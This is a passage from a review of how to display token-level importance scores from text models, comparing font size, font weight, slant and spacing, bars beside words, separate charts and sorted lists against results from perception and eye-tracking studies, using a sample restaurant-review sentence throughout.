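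Maurits and colleagues fitted a line to each person's estimates, where a slope of 1 meant the person had read the differences perfectly. Converted back from logarithms, the typical slope was about 1.2 with font size and 0.35 with area. People slightly overestimated the differences when font size showed the value and greatly underestimated them when area did. The researchers think participants judged by the height of the letters, which was easy to compare because all the words were horizontal and in capitals. Individual answers varied widely with both methods.

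Scaling a word's area to its frequency can hide differences in frequency. In one cloud scaled this way, the five words ranged from 2 to 10 letters, and their frequencies rose with length from 18 to 102. Longer words already cover more area, so the program hardly had to enlarge their letters, and all five words had nearly the same font size. When asked for the frequencies, 142 people reported no difference between the words.

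The same would happen to the restaurant sentence. If area were proportional to the score and "so" had 32-pixel letters, "funny" would get 29 pixels and "unfriendly" only 21. Readers who go by letter height would rank the three words in reverse order. Font size is therefore a better choice than area, though neither gives reliable ratios.

The overestimate with font size was much smaller than in Dhou's experiments. Maurits and colleagues asked for the value behind each word instead of its size, gave participants a reference value, and sorted the words, and any of these differences could explain the smaller overestimate. A legend showing sample words with their scores would give readers of a text a similar reference, but no one has tested whether it helps.

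### Weight, slant and letter spacing

Weight is the thickness of a letter's strokes. Most people know only regular and bold, but a variable font lets a program choose any weight in between. *NIV* (2026), a study of such fonts, lists weight, width, slant and optical size as the properties they most often let designers vary. Optical size adapts the design to the size of the type, usually with thicker strokes and wider spacing for small letters. A designer who shows scores by font size should keep optical size fixed, or small words will gain relatively heavy strokes unrelated to their scores.

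Bäuerle, Brath and El-Assady (2022), in *How Effective are Uni- and Multivariate Typographic Encodings?*, measured how many levels of weight, slant and letter spacing people can tell apart. Sixteen people took part in online sessions of three and a half hours each. In every trial, they sorted 22 short pieces of text into boxes, one for each level, and the researchers counted the pieces in the wrong box. The researchers repeated this with smaller and smaller steps between levels and with type of 12, 20 and 28 pixels.

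The researchers calculated the number of levels for each property by dividing its whole range by the smallest step that people could handle.

| Property | Range | Smallest workable step | Levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight, type below 20 px | 1 to 1000 | 300 | 4 |
| Weight, type of 28 px | 1 to 1000 | 100 | 10 |
| Slant | −45° to 45° | about 15° | 7 |
| Letter spacing | 0 to 10 mm | 0.9 mm | 11 |

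The steps come from the experiment, but the ranges are assumptions, and some are far too wide for readable text. In the font family described in *Parametric type design in the era of variable and color fonts* (2025), weight runs from 100 to 900, but slant runs only from upright to about 15°. That leaves two levels of slant, upright and slanted, instead of seven. The eleven levels of spacing require gaps of up to 10 mm between letters. At the widest level, "funny" would contain 40 mm of empty space and no longer look like a word.

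Weight is the most promising of the three. People sorted weights more accurately as the type got larger, probably because the strokes then differ by more pixels. Larger type helped with slant only up to a point, around 20 pixels for the larger steps in slant. Larger type also made spacing harder to judge, because the same gap looks smaller between larger letters.

Sorting by weight was also the least affected when a second property varied at the same time. People made no more errors in sorting by weight when slant or spacing varied too, although they took longer. Errors in sorting by slant rose almost sixfold when weight varied, and about 37-fold when spacing did. The 37-fold increase must have started from less than one error per trial, since there were only 22 pieces to sort. Still, it would be unwise to show one score by slant and another by spacing.

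Weight can mark a few important words but is too coarse for comparing all of them. Ordinary text is smaller than 20 pixels, so about four levels of weight is the realistic limit. If words with a score of zero get the regular weight of 400 and the strongest word gets 900, "so" gets 627, "funny" 855 and "unfriendly" 900. The gap between "so" and "funny" is 228, which is less than 300, so readers may not see it at 16 pixels, although one score is twice the other. Starting from the thinnest weight, 100, would widen the gap to 364, but most of the sentence would then be in hairline strokes that are hard to read.

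Even these limits may be optimistic for single words. Bäuerle and colleagues styled whole pieces of text, which contain more strokes to compare than a word such as "so", and participants could move the pieces next to each other. Sorting also doesn't require judging ratios, so the experiment can't show whether people see one weight as twice as heavy as another.

### From word clouds to sentences

All the experiments on font size used word clouds or isolated pairs of words, not running text. Some comparisons may be easier in a sentence, because words on the same line share a baseline and readers can compare the tops of their letters. Alexander and colleagues deliberately avoided shared baselines in their first experiment. Other comparisons may be harder in a sentence, because people reading for meaning pay less attention to one-pixel differences than people whose only task is to find them.

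Varying the font size also makes a sentence harder to read. If a program gives each line just enough room for its largest word, lines with high-scoring words end up further apart than the others. Fixed spacing avoids this, but then every line needs room for the largest possible word. With spacing of 1.2 times the font size, lines would be 38 pixels apart instead of 19. Larger words are also wider, so the restaurant sentence grows from about 374 pixels to about 537 in the typewriter-style font. Together, these changes nearly triple the space a text needs.

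The words also move when the scores change. If an auditor uses font size to compare two models' scores for the words in the same complaint, the lines break at different points in the two pictures, and the auditor has to find each word again before comparing it. Coloured backgrounds avoid this because they leave each word in the same place. Changing the weight also moves the words, but less, since bold letters are usually only a little wider.

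Large words can draw attention away from small ones. In the studies Felix and colleagues reviewed, people remembered larger words better, and sometimes found a small word faster when all the words were the same size. Drawing attention to the large words is useful when they are all the reader needs. But a reader who skims them may miss a low-scoring "not" in small type, which can reverse the meaning of the large word after it.

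### Negative scores

Font size alone doesn't show whether a score is positive or negative. If a designer tried to show this by giving the most negative score the smallest type and the most positive score the largest, "unfriendly" would shrink to 16 pixels and look like the least important word in the sentence. Words with almost no effect, such as "The", would be about 25 pixels tall.

Weight has the same difficulty. If negative scores made letters thinner than normal, the word that counted most against "positive" would be the faintest.

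Slant is the only one of these properties with two natural directions. Letters could lean to the right for positive scores and to the left for negative ones, and stay upright at zero. There are precedents on maps, including one shown by Brath and Banissi that uses both italics and backward-leaning italics for data. Within the 15° range common in fonts, slant could show a score's sign but hardly its size. Readers also associate italics with emphasis or titles, so they would need a legend.

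The simplest solution is to show the strength of a score with font size and its sign with letter colour. The blue and the red should have the same lightness, as with background colours.

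## Drawing bars next to words

Bars leave the words at their normal size and position, but they take up room. A designer can put the bars above or below each word in the text, in a separate chart with the words along its axis, or in a list of words sorted by score.

### Bar height

In the restaurant sentence, the strongest score (0.55) might get a bar of 20 pixels, with the other bars in proportion:

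bar height = 20 px × |score| / 0.55

Unlike font sizes, bars don't need a minimum to keep the words legible, so they preserve the ratios between scores. The bar for "funny" is about 18 pixels and the bar for "so" about 9, a ratio of 2. The table compares this with two alternatives discussed below.

| Word | Score | In the text, 20 px for 0.55 | In the text, 20 px for 1 | Separate chart, 200 px for 0.55 |
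|---|---|---|---|---|
| unfriendly | −0.55 | 20 px | 11 px | 200 px |
| funny | 0.50 | 18.2 px | 10 px | 182 px |
| so | 0.25 | 9.1 px | 5 px | 91 px |
| but | 0.10 | 3.6 px | 2 px | 36 px |
| waiter | 0.05 | 1.8 px | 1 px | 18 px |
| was | −0.03 | 1.1 px | 0.6 px | 11 px |
| The | 0.02 | 0.7 px | 0.4 px | 7 px |

Small scores are hard to read as bars. The bar for "the" is less than one pixel tall, so an ordinary screen shows it as a faint line or not at all, and readers can't tell whether the model used the word slightly or ignored it. Very pale backgrounds have the same problem. Rounding bar heights to whole pixels also adds errors. The bar for "but" becomes 4 pixels tall instead of 3.6, which makes the bar for "funny" look 4.5 times as tall as the one for "but" instead of 5 times.

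Twenty pixels is also short compared with the bars in most experiments. Heer and Bostock found larger errors with charts 40 pixels tall, twice the height of these bars, than with taller charts. Goffin, Willett and colleagues (2014), in *Exploring the Placement and Design of Word-Scale Visualizations*, describe a similar study of line charts, in which people judged differences less accurately and more slowly when the charts were very short. The researchers who ran that study recommended a height of 24 pixels.

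### Equal widths

All the bars should have the same width, whatever the length of the word. If every bar is 8 pixels wide and the bar for "funny" is twice as tall as the bar for "so", it also has twice the area, so readers see the same ratio whether they compare heights or areas. If each bar were as wide as its word, the bar for "funny" would have five times the area of the bar for "so" in a typewriter-style font. Schuff and colleagues found that word length no longer affected people's ratings when bars replaced colour.

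Equal widths also help the bars show the importance of phrases correctly. The bars for "so" and "funny" have a combined height of 27 pixels, against 20 for "unfriendly", in proportion to their scores of 0.75 and 0.55. With coloured backgrounds, "unfriendly" had more colour in total because it has more letters. No one seems to have tested whether readers can add up bars by eye.

The narrowest token limits how wide the bars can be. In 16-pixel Times New Roman, a full stop is only about 4 pixels wide, so a wider bar extends over the neighbouring tokens unless the program adds space.

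This limit is a bigger problem for horizontal bars. In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations* (Carvallo, Parra and colleagues, 2025), five medical experts generally rated horizontal bars beneath each word of medical abstracts less helpful than coloured backgrounds. Horizontal bars require a choice of scale that vertical bars avoid. If all the bars use one scale, the longest ones run under neighbouring words. If the full score is instead the width of the word, a bar's length also depends on the length of its word. A half-score bar under "unfriendly" is 48 pixels long, while a full-score bar under "so" is only 19.

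### Fixed marks at 0 and 1

Schuff and colleagues drew bars with fixed points for 0 and 1. Without the point for 1, a reader can see that one bar is taller than another but not how close either is to the maximum.

Experiments on memory for bars suggest how much it helps to mark the full range. In *No Mark is an Island*, McColeman, Harrison and colleagues showed people a bar for half a second, then had them redraw it with the mouse elsewhere on the screen. The bar stood alone, next to a second bar marking 100%, or inside a stacked bar that showed the whole range. Four experiments used bars and two used dots, with an axis in place of the second bar. The median error was 3.9 to 5.6 percentage points of the full range when the bar or dot stood alone, 2.7 to 3.8 when it had a reference beside it, and 2.4 to 3.0 when it was part of the reference.

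The full range also introduced a bias. In the stacked bars, people redrew values between 25% and 49% about 1 to 3 points too low on average. Their answers for values between 51% and 75% ranged from slightly too low to about 1 point too high. They seem to have used the unmarked middle as a boundary and remembered values as further from it than they were. In a frame from 0 to 1, "unfriendly" at 0.55 might seem further above a word at 0.45 than it is. But 3 points of a 20-pixel frame is 0.6 pixels, so the bias is too small to justify leaving out the frame.

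A better reason to hesitate is that the bars get shorter. When the top of a 20-pixel frame stands for 1, the bar for "funny" shrinks from 18 pixels to 10 and the bar for "but" shrinks to 2. If the scores in a collection of texts rarely go above 0.6, a designer can set the top mark at 0.6 and state that value in the legend. The marks still mean the same thing in every sentence, and the bars keep most of their height.

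### Making room between the lines

Lines of 16-pixel text are normally about 19 pixels apart. Adding 20-pixel bars and a small gap increases this to about 40 pixels, so the text becomes twice as tall but no wider. Using font sizes from 16 to 32 pixels, by comparison, nearly tripled the space the text needed.

Goffin and colleagues compare places for small graphics in text. A graphic between two words pushes the following words along, and it can't be taller than the letters unless the line spacing increases. A graphic between the lines leaves the words where they are. It should almost touch its own word and stay clear of the other line, or readers may match it with the wrong word. Aviz's *Sparklificator*, an open-source library for web pages, can place small bar charts above words, to their right or overlapping them, with adjustable size and spacing.

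There is little evidence that a graphic's exact position affects how well people read. In *Exploring the Effect of Word-Scale Visualizations on Reading Behavior* (2015), people read sentences with or without small graphics and then answered questions. The position had little or no effect on reading performance. According to a later summary in *Visual Embellishments are Potential Distractions in Double-Column Reading* (Hu, Stokes and colleagues, 2026), the 12 participants were doctoral students in computer science, and most of them preferred the graphics above the sentence. The sentences stood alone and were double-spaced, so the graphics had more room than in an ordinary paragraph.

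The bars can also stay hidden until the reader points at a word. This leaves the text uncluttered, and the lines can stay close together if the bar appears on top of the text. But readers see only one bar at a time, so they have to compare it with bars they remember. Goffin and colleagues note that comparison is harder when graphics appear individually.

### Negative scores

Bars can show the sign without colour by rising above or hanging below a zero line drawn over the words. In the restaurant sentence, the bar for "funny" takes up about 18 pixels above the zero line and the bar for "unfriendly" takes up 20 below it, so the lines of text end up almost 60 pixels apart.

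Bar lengths are also harder to compare when the bars point in opposite directions. The bars for "funny" and "unfriendly" start from the same line but end on different sides of it, so the reader has to compare their lengths, which differ by only 2 pixels.

Placing positive bars above the words and negative bars below them takes just as much room. It also brings the negative bars of one line close to the positive bars of the next, which makes it easy to mix them up.

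The most compact solution is to draw all bars upwards and colour them by sign, for example blue for positive and red for negative. The lines stay 40 pixels apart, and the tops of the bars show that "unfriendly" had the larger effect. Judging by the experiment of Lee and colleagues, the colours should hardly interfere with reading the lengths. This version suits readers who mainly want to know which words mattered most. Bars that point up or down are clearer for those who mainly want to know which words counted against a label, and they don't depend on colour vision.

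### Words on different lines

Bars rank high for accuracy because they share a baseline, but a line break puts them on different baselines. In a column 320 pixels wide, roughly the width of a small phone, the restaurant sentence breaks after "so", and "funny" moves to the second line. Its bar is still twice as tall as the bar for "so", but it starts 40 pixels lower, so its top is 31 pixels below the top of the shorter bar. The reader has to compare the bars' lengths instead of the positions of their tops, and Cleveland and McGill measured a typical error about twice as large for lengths.

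Line breaks depend on the width of the window, so two people reading the same explanation may be able to compare different pairs of words. A designer can keep a short phrase like "so funny" on one line with a non-breaking space, but this doesn't help with words in different sentences. Frames around the bars should restore some of the accuracy lost when the bars are on different lines.

The redrawing experiments are a reason to worry less about words that are far apart. In some of them, people redrew a bar either level with the original or higher or lower on the screen. McColeman and colleagues expected people to do better when the bars were level, but found no difference. People had to remember one bar rather than judge the ratio between two visible ones, so this doesn't contradict the older result. But someone who looks at a word in the first line and then searches for another in the tenth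 also relies on memory, so a common baseline might not help them much.

### A separate chart

A chart outside the text gives all the bars one baseline, wherever the lines of text break. For a single sentence, the chart can place the words in their usual order along a horizontal axis. The restaurant sentence would be about 374 pixels wide, the same as on one line of text.

A longer text doesn't fit on a horizontal axis unless the designer turns the words sideways, which makes them hard to read. It is easier to run the axis down the page, with one word per row and a horizontal bar beside it. The bars can then be much longer, because they don't have to fit between lines of text. If a score of 0.55 gets a 200-pixel bar, "funny" gets 182 pixels and "so" gets 91. Even "The" gets 7, enough to distinguish it from a word with a score of zero. Negative bars can run to the left of the zero line without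 needing extra rows.

Drawing bars next to words makes the text taller. The table gives rough heights for a text of 300 words, with ten words to a line and rows 19 pixels high. The plain text would be 570 pixels high.

| Layout | Height | Bars with a common baseline | Order of the words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bars above the words | 1,200 px | Those on the same line | Kept |
| Bars above and below a zero line | 1,800 px | Those on the same line | Kept |
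| Chart with one word per row | 5,700 px | All | Kept, but hard to read as sentences |
| Sorted list of the top 20 words | 380 px | All | Lost |

A 5,700-pixel chart fills more than five ordinary screens, and words on different screens are no easier to compare than words on different lines. For long texts, it makes more sense to draw one bar per sentence, showing the sum of its scores, and let the reader open a sentence to see its words. But the sum can hide strong effects in opposite directions. The restaurant sentence has a total of 0.39, including 0.05 for its full stop, even though "unfriendly" counted strongly against the label.

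Readers also have to look back and forth between the chart and the text. The program can help by highlighting a word in the text when they point at its bar, much as SHAP's text plot links its chart to the words.

### A list sorted by score

Sorting the words makes two of the reading tasks almost trivial, because the top word comes first and the rows are in rank order. It also puts words with similar scores next to each other, which makes small differences easier to see. If the reader only wants the strongest words, a few rows are enough, but the list should state how much of the total score the omitted words account for.

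The designer has to decide how to sort the words. If the scores run from most positive to most negative, "unfriendly" comes last, although it had the strongest effect in the sentence. A list that shows only the top 20 words of a long text would leave out such a word. Sorting by absolute value puts "unfriendly" first, and the direction or colour of its bar shows that it counted against the label.

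Sorting the words by score loses their order in the text, which readers need to make sense of the scores. A high score for "good" means something different in "good food" than in "not good", but a sorted list may put "not" twenty rows away from "good". In the restaurant sentence, "so" is next to "funny" in the list only because their scores rank next to each other.

Repeated words cause more trouble. Suppose the review also contains "so slow", where "so" has a score of −0.20. Two rows labelled only "so" would be confusing, while a single row with the sum, 0.05, would make the word look unimportant. Each row should therefore show one occurrence with a few words from either side.

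A list has room for exact numbers and should include them. Hu and colleagues review studies in which small charts in tables helped people see patterns faster than numbers alone did, but were sometimes too imprecise for looking up particular values.

### Remembering the height of a bar

People make errors with bars even when every bar has a clear baseline. When people redrew a single bar in McColeman and colleagues' experiments, their typical error was about 10% of its height. For the "funny" bar, that is 1.8 pixels, exactly the difference in height between it and the "unfriendly" bar. Someone who has to remember one of these bars while finding the other could easily misjudge which is taller.

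The shape of a bar also affects how people remember its height. In *Truth or Square* (Ceja, McColeman and colleagues, 2020), 25 students saw bars of equal area but different proportions, then dragged the top of a new bar to the height they remembered. The table shows the average errors.

| Shape | Width and height | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Wide | 414 × 36 px | 4.8 px too tall |
| Square | 122 × 122 px | 0.1 px too tall |
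| Tall | 36 × 414 px | 13.9 px too short |

People seem to remember bars as closer to square than they were. This explains why one earlier study, which used a wide block of bars, found that people overestimate bars, while another, which used a tall single bar, found that people underestimate them. The errors went in the same directions in a second experiment, where every bar was 122 pixels wide, like equal-width bars in a text.

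In a third experiment, students traced a bar that was still visible. They no longer made tall bars too short, so Ceja and colleagues conclude that the bias arises mainly in memory. The evidence is much better for tall bars than for wide ones. Students drew wide bars about 4 pixels too tall even when tracing them. This error was not detectably smaller than the error in bars drawn from memory, and it could come from a habit of dragging the mouse slightly too far.

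With bars 8 pixels wide, "funny" is tall, "so" is nearly square and "but" is wide. If the bias works the same way at this size, readers will remember "funny" as too short and "but" as too tall, so the ratio of 5 between their heights will seem smaller. Narrower bars would make both "funny" and "so" clearly tall, which might make the errors for those two words more alike. This is speculative, since the bars that Ceja and colleagues analysed had no side much shorter than 36 pixels. They estimate that shape matters about half as much as the choice between position and length, so a designer should deal with baselines first.

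### How small graphics affect reading

Bars between the lines could also disturb reading. Researchers have studied this with word-sized graphics, which are charts or symbols small enough to fit in a line of text. *Graphing Inline* (2026) collects 909 uses of such graphics in scientific papers, some to show data and others to show what a word means.

Huth, Koch and colleagues (2024), in *Eye Tracking on Text Reading with Visual Enhancements*, recorded the eye movements of 12 people who read short texts about animals and answered a question about each from memory. The first experiment compared plain text with text that had highlighted words and text that had icons after words. The second compared plain text with text that had small bar, line and pie charts, where the words that matched parts of the charts were coloured. About half of the facts in each text had a visual addition. The last column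 of the table shows the share of reading time people spent looking at the additions or, in plain text, at the equivalent facts.

| Display | Reading time | Correct answers | Looking at additions or facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: plain text | 54 s | 43% | 10% |
| Experiment 1: highlights | 52 s | 40% | 20% |
| Experiment 1: icons | 50 s | 51% | 8% |
| Experiment 2: plain text | 64 s | 65% | 16% |
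| Experiment 2: small charts | 52 s | 64% | 27% |

Highlights and charts clearly attracted attention. People read texts with charts about 12 seconds faster than plain text, found them less annoying, and answered no fewer questions correctly. They liked the bar charts best. The other differences in time and accuracy could be due to chance. A few participants found highlights or charts too distracting, and Huth and colleagues advise designers to use them only for the most important parts of a text.

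The speed advantage is weak evidence that bars would help readers with token scores. Each chart summarised several numbers from a sentence, while a bar above a word adds a number that the sentence doesn't contain. The charts also came with coloured words, so it's unclear which of the two helped. *GistVis* (Hu and colleagues, 2025) has the same problem, because it presents a program that highlights words as well as generating small charts for documents full of data. Its 12 test readers found the task less demanding than with plain text, but they were no faster or more accurate.

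A newer but even smaller study had less favourable results. In September 2026, Hu and colleagues published eye-tracking data from six people who read four two-column articles. Vertical eye movements, which can indicate rereading, were slightly more frequent on average in the articles with graphics, but they increased for three people and decreased for the other three. The researchers found no difference in comprehension. All six people read an article with coloured circles after a key word more slowly than a plain one, while four read an article with small data charts faster than its plain counterpart. Each version used a different article, so the text may have caused these differences.

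*The Impact of Visual Segmentation on Lexical Word Recognition* (Termuende, Larson and Nacenta, 2025), a larger study, tested how marks affect the reading of single words. In its experiments, 192 people decided as quickly as possible whether a string of letters was a real word. Underlines, outlines, colours, extra spaces or connecting strokes divided some words into syllables or sounds. In the first experiment, every kind of mark slowed people down, by about 25 to 84 milliseconds per word. Underlines were among the least disruptive marks, and outlines around syllables were the most disruptive.

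At that rate, marks on every word of a 300-word text would add 8 to 25 seconds. A single bar above a word should slow reading less, because it doesn't touch the letters or divide the word. Still, the result is a reason to keep bars clear of the letters and to let people switch them off during a first reading.

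## Experiments that compare colour, size and bars directly

Researchers have mostly studied colour, font size and bars in separate experiments, with different people and different questions. Good results for one display are therefore weak evidence that it works better than another. A few teams have tested several displays on the same task, but no display did best in every experiment, mainly because the tasks differed between experiments.

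### One set of scores in three displays

After their two experiments on coloured words, Schuff and colleagues ran a third that compared plain colour, corrected colour and bars. Plain colour was their earlier white-to-red scale, and corrected colour was the same scale adjusted for expected misreadings. They chose 150 new review sentences and replaced the random scores with integrated gradients from a real sentiment model.

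Sixty new participants each saw 50 sentences per display and rated one word in each sentence on the seven-point scale from the earlier experiments. This gave 9,000 ratings in total. Everyone saw the sentences in the same order, but the order of the displays varied.

### How the corrected colours work

The correction makes a word's background paler if readers are likely to overrate the word, and stronger if they are likely to underrate it. The program predicts this with the GAMM that the researchers had fitted to the English ratings from their first study. It goes through the sentence one word at a time:

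1. It predicts how important the word will seem with its current colour, in its actual sentence. It makes this prediction for all 7,500 combinations of the 50 people and 150 sentences in the first study and takes the average, so that no single person's habits decide the result.
2. It predicts how important a word with the same original score would seem in a reference context, which is a fixed combination of word length, sentence length, sentiment and the other factors.
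3. It subtracts the reference prediction from the prediction for the actual word. The result is the expected bias, which is positive if readers are likely to overrate the word and negative if they are likely to underrate it.
4. It moves the word's score a small step in the opposite direction, without going below 0 or above 1.
5. It does the same for the next word, and goes through the whole sentence again for a fixed number of rounds.

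The size of the step depends on the round:

new score = old score − *α* × (1 − (*k* − 1)/*n*)² × sign(bias)

Here *k* is the current round, *n* is the number of rounds and *α* is the size of the first step. The sign is 1 if readers are likely to overrate the word and −1 if they are likely to underrate it. With 100 rounds, the step in round 51 is a quarter of the first. The program needs many rounds because the predictions depend on how each word's colour ranks in its sentence, and changing one colour can change the rank of the others.

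In one of the researchers' examples, "many thanks 2scompany ...", the GAMM predicted that readers would overrate "thanks" and underrate the rest, especially the dots. After 100 rounds, "thanks" was paler, the other three items had stronger colours, and almost none of the predicted bias remained. In the restaurant sentence, the program would probably make the colours of "so" and "funny" more similar, because "so" is short and "funny" expresses a strong opinion.

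In the published examples, the correction removed 76% to 100% of the predicted bias. But the same GAMM produced both the correction and the prediction, so these figures only show that the program worked as intended.

The choice of reference context also matters. To find a neutral one, Schuff and colleagues drew 10,001 random combinations of features and picked the one with the median predicted importance at a score of 0.5. It describes a word of 24.6 characters in a sentence of 4.1 words. No such word exists, but the program uses it only for comparison. A bigger practical problem is that random combinations include many words far longer than ordinary ones. If the reference word seems more important to readers than a typical word would, the program will strengthen most of the colours in a text.

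### Which biases remained

Near the middle of the seven-point scale, corrected colours got ratings about 0.8 of a point higher than plain colours, and bars got ratings a little under half a point lower. These differences are 1.11 and 0.60 units on the GAMM's hidden scale. One rating point in that middle range covers about 1.4 units.

Ratings rose with the score in much the same way for plain colours and bars. The researchers find this remarkable because the two displays look so different. Corrected colours mainly raised the ratings of words with low scores.

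The table shows which other factors affected the ratings in each display. As before, "Yes" means that ratings varied with the factor more than chance would easily explain.

| Factor | Plain colour | Corrected colour | Bars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word length | Yes | Yes, in a different way | No |
| Rank of the score in its sentence | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Word frequency | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Practice | No | No | Yes |
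| Sentence length | No | Yes | No |
| Sentiment of the word | No | Yes | No |
| Capital letters | No | Yes | No |
| Position in the sentence | No | No | Yes |
| Grammatical role | No | No | No |

The clearest benefit of bars was that word length no longer mattered. The curve for word length was almost flat, as one would expect if the bias with colour came from long words having a larger coloured area.

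Bars did not remove the effect of rank, although the researchers had expected them to. A bar has fixed marks for 0 and 1, so a reader could judge it without looking at any other word, but people apparently compared the words anyway. The word "so" may therefore seem less important in a sentence with several taller bars than in one where the same bar is the tallest. A word's neighbours might also affect how important it seems when bars are used, but Jacovi and colleagues tested this only with colour.

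The researchers count the flat practice curve for corrected colours as a success because ratings of plain colours had drifted upwards in their earlier studies. But in this study, the drift with plain colours could easily have been due to chance (*p* = 0.26), so there may have been little to correct. Ratings with bars started high and fell over time, but this drift did not differ significantly from the drift with plain colours.

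Overall, the correction seems to have done more harm than good. Six factors affected the ratings of corrected colours, compared with three for plain colours. Sentence length is the clearest example. In the first study, people gave lower ratings to words in longer sentences, so the program strengthened the colours in those sentences. In the third study, sentence length had no clear effect on the ratings of plain colours. The correction was therefore probably unnecessary for these readers and introduced a new bias.

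Some of the weaker results in the table may be false alarms, because with nine factors and three displays, chance alone would produce one or two. The weakest include the effects of practice and position with bars, and of word length and capital letters with corrected colours (*p* between 0.017 and 0.026). The effect of sentence length on corrected colours is much stronger (*p* < 0.0001).

Corrected colours have another drawback, which a better model of readers would not fix. Two words with the same score can get different colours, so no legend can show which score a colour stands for. A reader who checks the corrected colour of "so" against the legend would get the wrong score.

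The order of the displays also affected the ratings of both kinds of colour, but not of bars. Readers of a coloured text may have relied on what they had seen before because the text has no fixed marks for 0 and 1. This explanation is tentative because only about ten people saw each of the six possible orders.

### Ratings without a correct answer

This experiment can reveal bias, but it can't show which display people read most accurately, because an importance rating has no correct value. If people give "so" an average rating of 3 when it has a coloured background and 2 when it has a bar, neither rating is wrong.

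If people rated every word 4, word length wouldn't affect their ratings, but they would have learned nothing about the scores. In this experiment, ratings rose clearly with the score in all three displays. Bars could still have removed the effect of word length without helping anyone see that "unfriendly" (0.55) scored slightly higher than "funny" (0.50). To find out, researchers need to ask a question with a correct answer, such as which of the two words has the higher score.

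### Four tasks with lists of keywords

Felix and colleagues asked questions of this kind in four online studies of what they call keyword summaries. A keyword summary is a set of words from a collection of documents, each with a value such as its frequency or relevance. The researchers showed the values in four ways:

- the size of the letters
- the colour intensity of the letters
- the length of a horizontal bar under the word
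- the area of a circle beside the word

They arranged the words in rows, in columns or as a word cloud. The table summarises the results.

| Task | People | Best encodings | Effect of layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the ratio between two marked words | 60 | Bars and circles | Columns best, word cloud worst |
| Find a given word | 60 | Font size and colour | Rows slightly slower, but the evidence is weak |
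| Match the words to a topic | 150 | No clear difference | No strong effect, columns possibly worse |
| Discover topics in the words | 150 | No clear difference | No clear difference |

The ratio task applied Cleveland and McGill's question to words. People saw 24 words, two of them marked with red triangles. They picked the marked word with the smaller value and estimated the ratio between the two values. Each person made 12 judgements with each encoding, and 20 people worked with each layout.

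Bars and circles as a group clearly gave smaller errors than font size and colour, but bars were only slightly better than circles. Bars in columns were the most accurate combination. The bars in a column start from the same left edge, so readers can compare the positions of their right ends. In a row, each horizontal bar starts under its own word, so readers can compare only lengths. Vertical bars above a line of text share a baseline, so the weaker result for rows may not apply to them.

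The design of the experiment may also have put font size and colour at a disadvantage. The 24 values ran from 10 to about 91, each about 10% larger than the last. If font size were proportional to the value, the smallest word would be 8 pixels and the largest 73. If the font sizes covered a narrower range, even someone who measured the letters exactly would get the wrong ratio. Colour was probably harder to judge because it was in the thin strokes of the letters instead of the background. A heat map might therefore do somewhat better, although Lee and colleagues also found large errors with coloured marks that had no letters.

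In the search task, people looked for a given word in a set of 50. They found it about 1.2 seconds faster when font size or colour showed the values than when bars or circles did. The advantage was greater for words with medium or large values and almost disappeared for words with small ones. Felix and colleagues suspect that the bars and circles get in the way of the search. People also found words in the top left about 1.6 seconds faster than words in the bottom right.

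An auditor who checks whether a person's name influenced a decision also has to find a specific word. But if the model worked as it should, the name has a low importance score, and font size and colour hardly speed up the search for low-scoring words. In running text, the auditor can use the meaning of the sentences to find the name, which isn't possible in a list of keywords.

In the other two tasks, people had to understand the words together. In the topic-matching task, they had ten seconds to decide which of four medical specialties a set of 24 words described. Thirty people used each encoding, and another 30 saw the values as plain numbers. None of the five groups did clearly better or worse than the others.

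For topic discovery, each person spent 30 seconds studying a single set of words from bad reviews of doctors, then described from memory the problems they had noticed. The four problems to find were manners, mistakes, waiting times and money. The groups found roughly 55 to 75% of them on average, and people who saw the words without any values did at least as well as the rest. The paper calls coloured letters clearly worse than words without values in one place, but elsewhere says the results overlap too much for any firm conclusion.

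The experiment may have missed a real difference, because only 30 people used each encoding and each person saw only one set of words. Still, the lack of a clear winner fits an earlier study by Alexander and Gleicher, reviewed by Felix and colleagues, in which people named topics equally well from word clouds and from plain lists sorted by frequency.

The values did influence what people noticed. In an unplanned analysis, people mentioned a problem more often when its words had large values. With token scores, this could help a reader who wants to know what the model relied on, but a reader who also has to judge the review may overlook a complaint that the model did not use.

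Felix and colleagues recommend columns with bars for people who need both to find words and to compare values. This layout is similar to a separate chart with one word per row.

### Which marks stand out

Programs that display text often mark words, such as names or search results, without showing a value for each one. In *Guidelines for Effective Usage of Text Highlighting Techniques*, Strobelt, Oelke and colleagues (2016) ranked nine such techniques by how well the marked words stood out, and larger type came first.

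Johnson describes the three online experiments in more detail in slides that share the paper's title. In the first, 45 people searched a 673-word text for 20 words with the same mark, trying to find as many as possible before time ran out. Larger letters, borders and colour worked well, while italics and wider letter spacing worked badly. Large letters stick out above the line and fill the white space around them, and a border makes a word look bigger, whereas slanted strokes and uneven gaps already occur in ordinary text.

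The other two experiments tested pairs of techniques for marking words. Each text had 20 words with one mark, 20 with another and 20 with both. In one experiment, 30 people had to select only the words with one particular mark. In the other, 24 people had to select only the words with both marks. In some pairs, the two marks interfered with each other significantly. Underlining and wider spacing were the only pair that people found more easily together than either mark alone.

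These results matter for displays that use one property for the strength of a score and another for its sign. When readers need to find words with both marks, the pairs that the guidelines recommend include larger type with red letters. If large letters mean a strong score and red letters a negative one, readers would search in the same way for the words that counted most against a label. For two marks that should be equally easy to see, separately and together, the recommended pairs include larger type with a yellow background. But each word in these experiments was either large or normal, and either coloured or not. Several sizes and shades in the same text might interfere with each other more.

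Strobelt and colleagues also published a one-page correction, *Errata to "Guidelines for Effective Usage of Text Highlighting Techniques"* (2016), which anyone relying on the exact ranking should check.

A mark that stands out can also make a text harder to read. Borders were among the strongest marks in the search task, but outlines around parts of words slowed readers in Termuende and colleagues' experiments. Coloured letters disrupted reading the least of the five techniques they tested, adding about 33 milliseconds per word. A border around a whole word may disrupt reading less than an outline around part of it, because it doesn't split the word.

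In *Seeing Things in the Clouds*, Bateman, Gutwin and Nacenta (2008) asked people to select words from tag clouds in which nine visual properties varied, with no right answer set in advance. Font size and weight influenced the choices more than colour intensity, the number of letters or the area of the word. When several properties varied at once, no single one dominated.

This last result is a reason not to use several properties without a clear purpose. If "funny" is large, "so" is bold and "unfriendly" has a strong colour, readers may disagree about which word the designer wanted them to notice. The experiment measured what attracts people's attention, so it can't show how well they read the values that these properties represent.

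### Why no display always wins

Font size worked best when people searched for marked words, but poorly when they estimated ratios. These results are compatible, because noticing a large word doesn't require judging how large it is. Readers may take longer to find a word marked with a bar, but they can then judge the ratio better.

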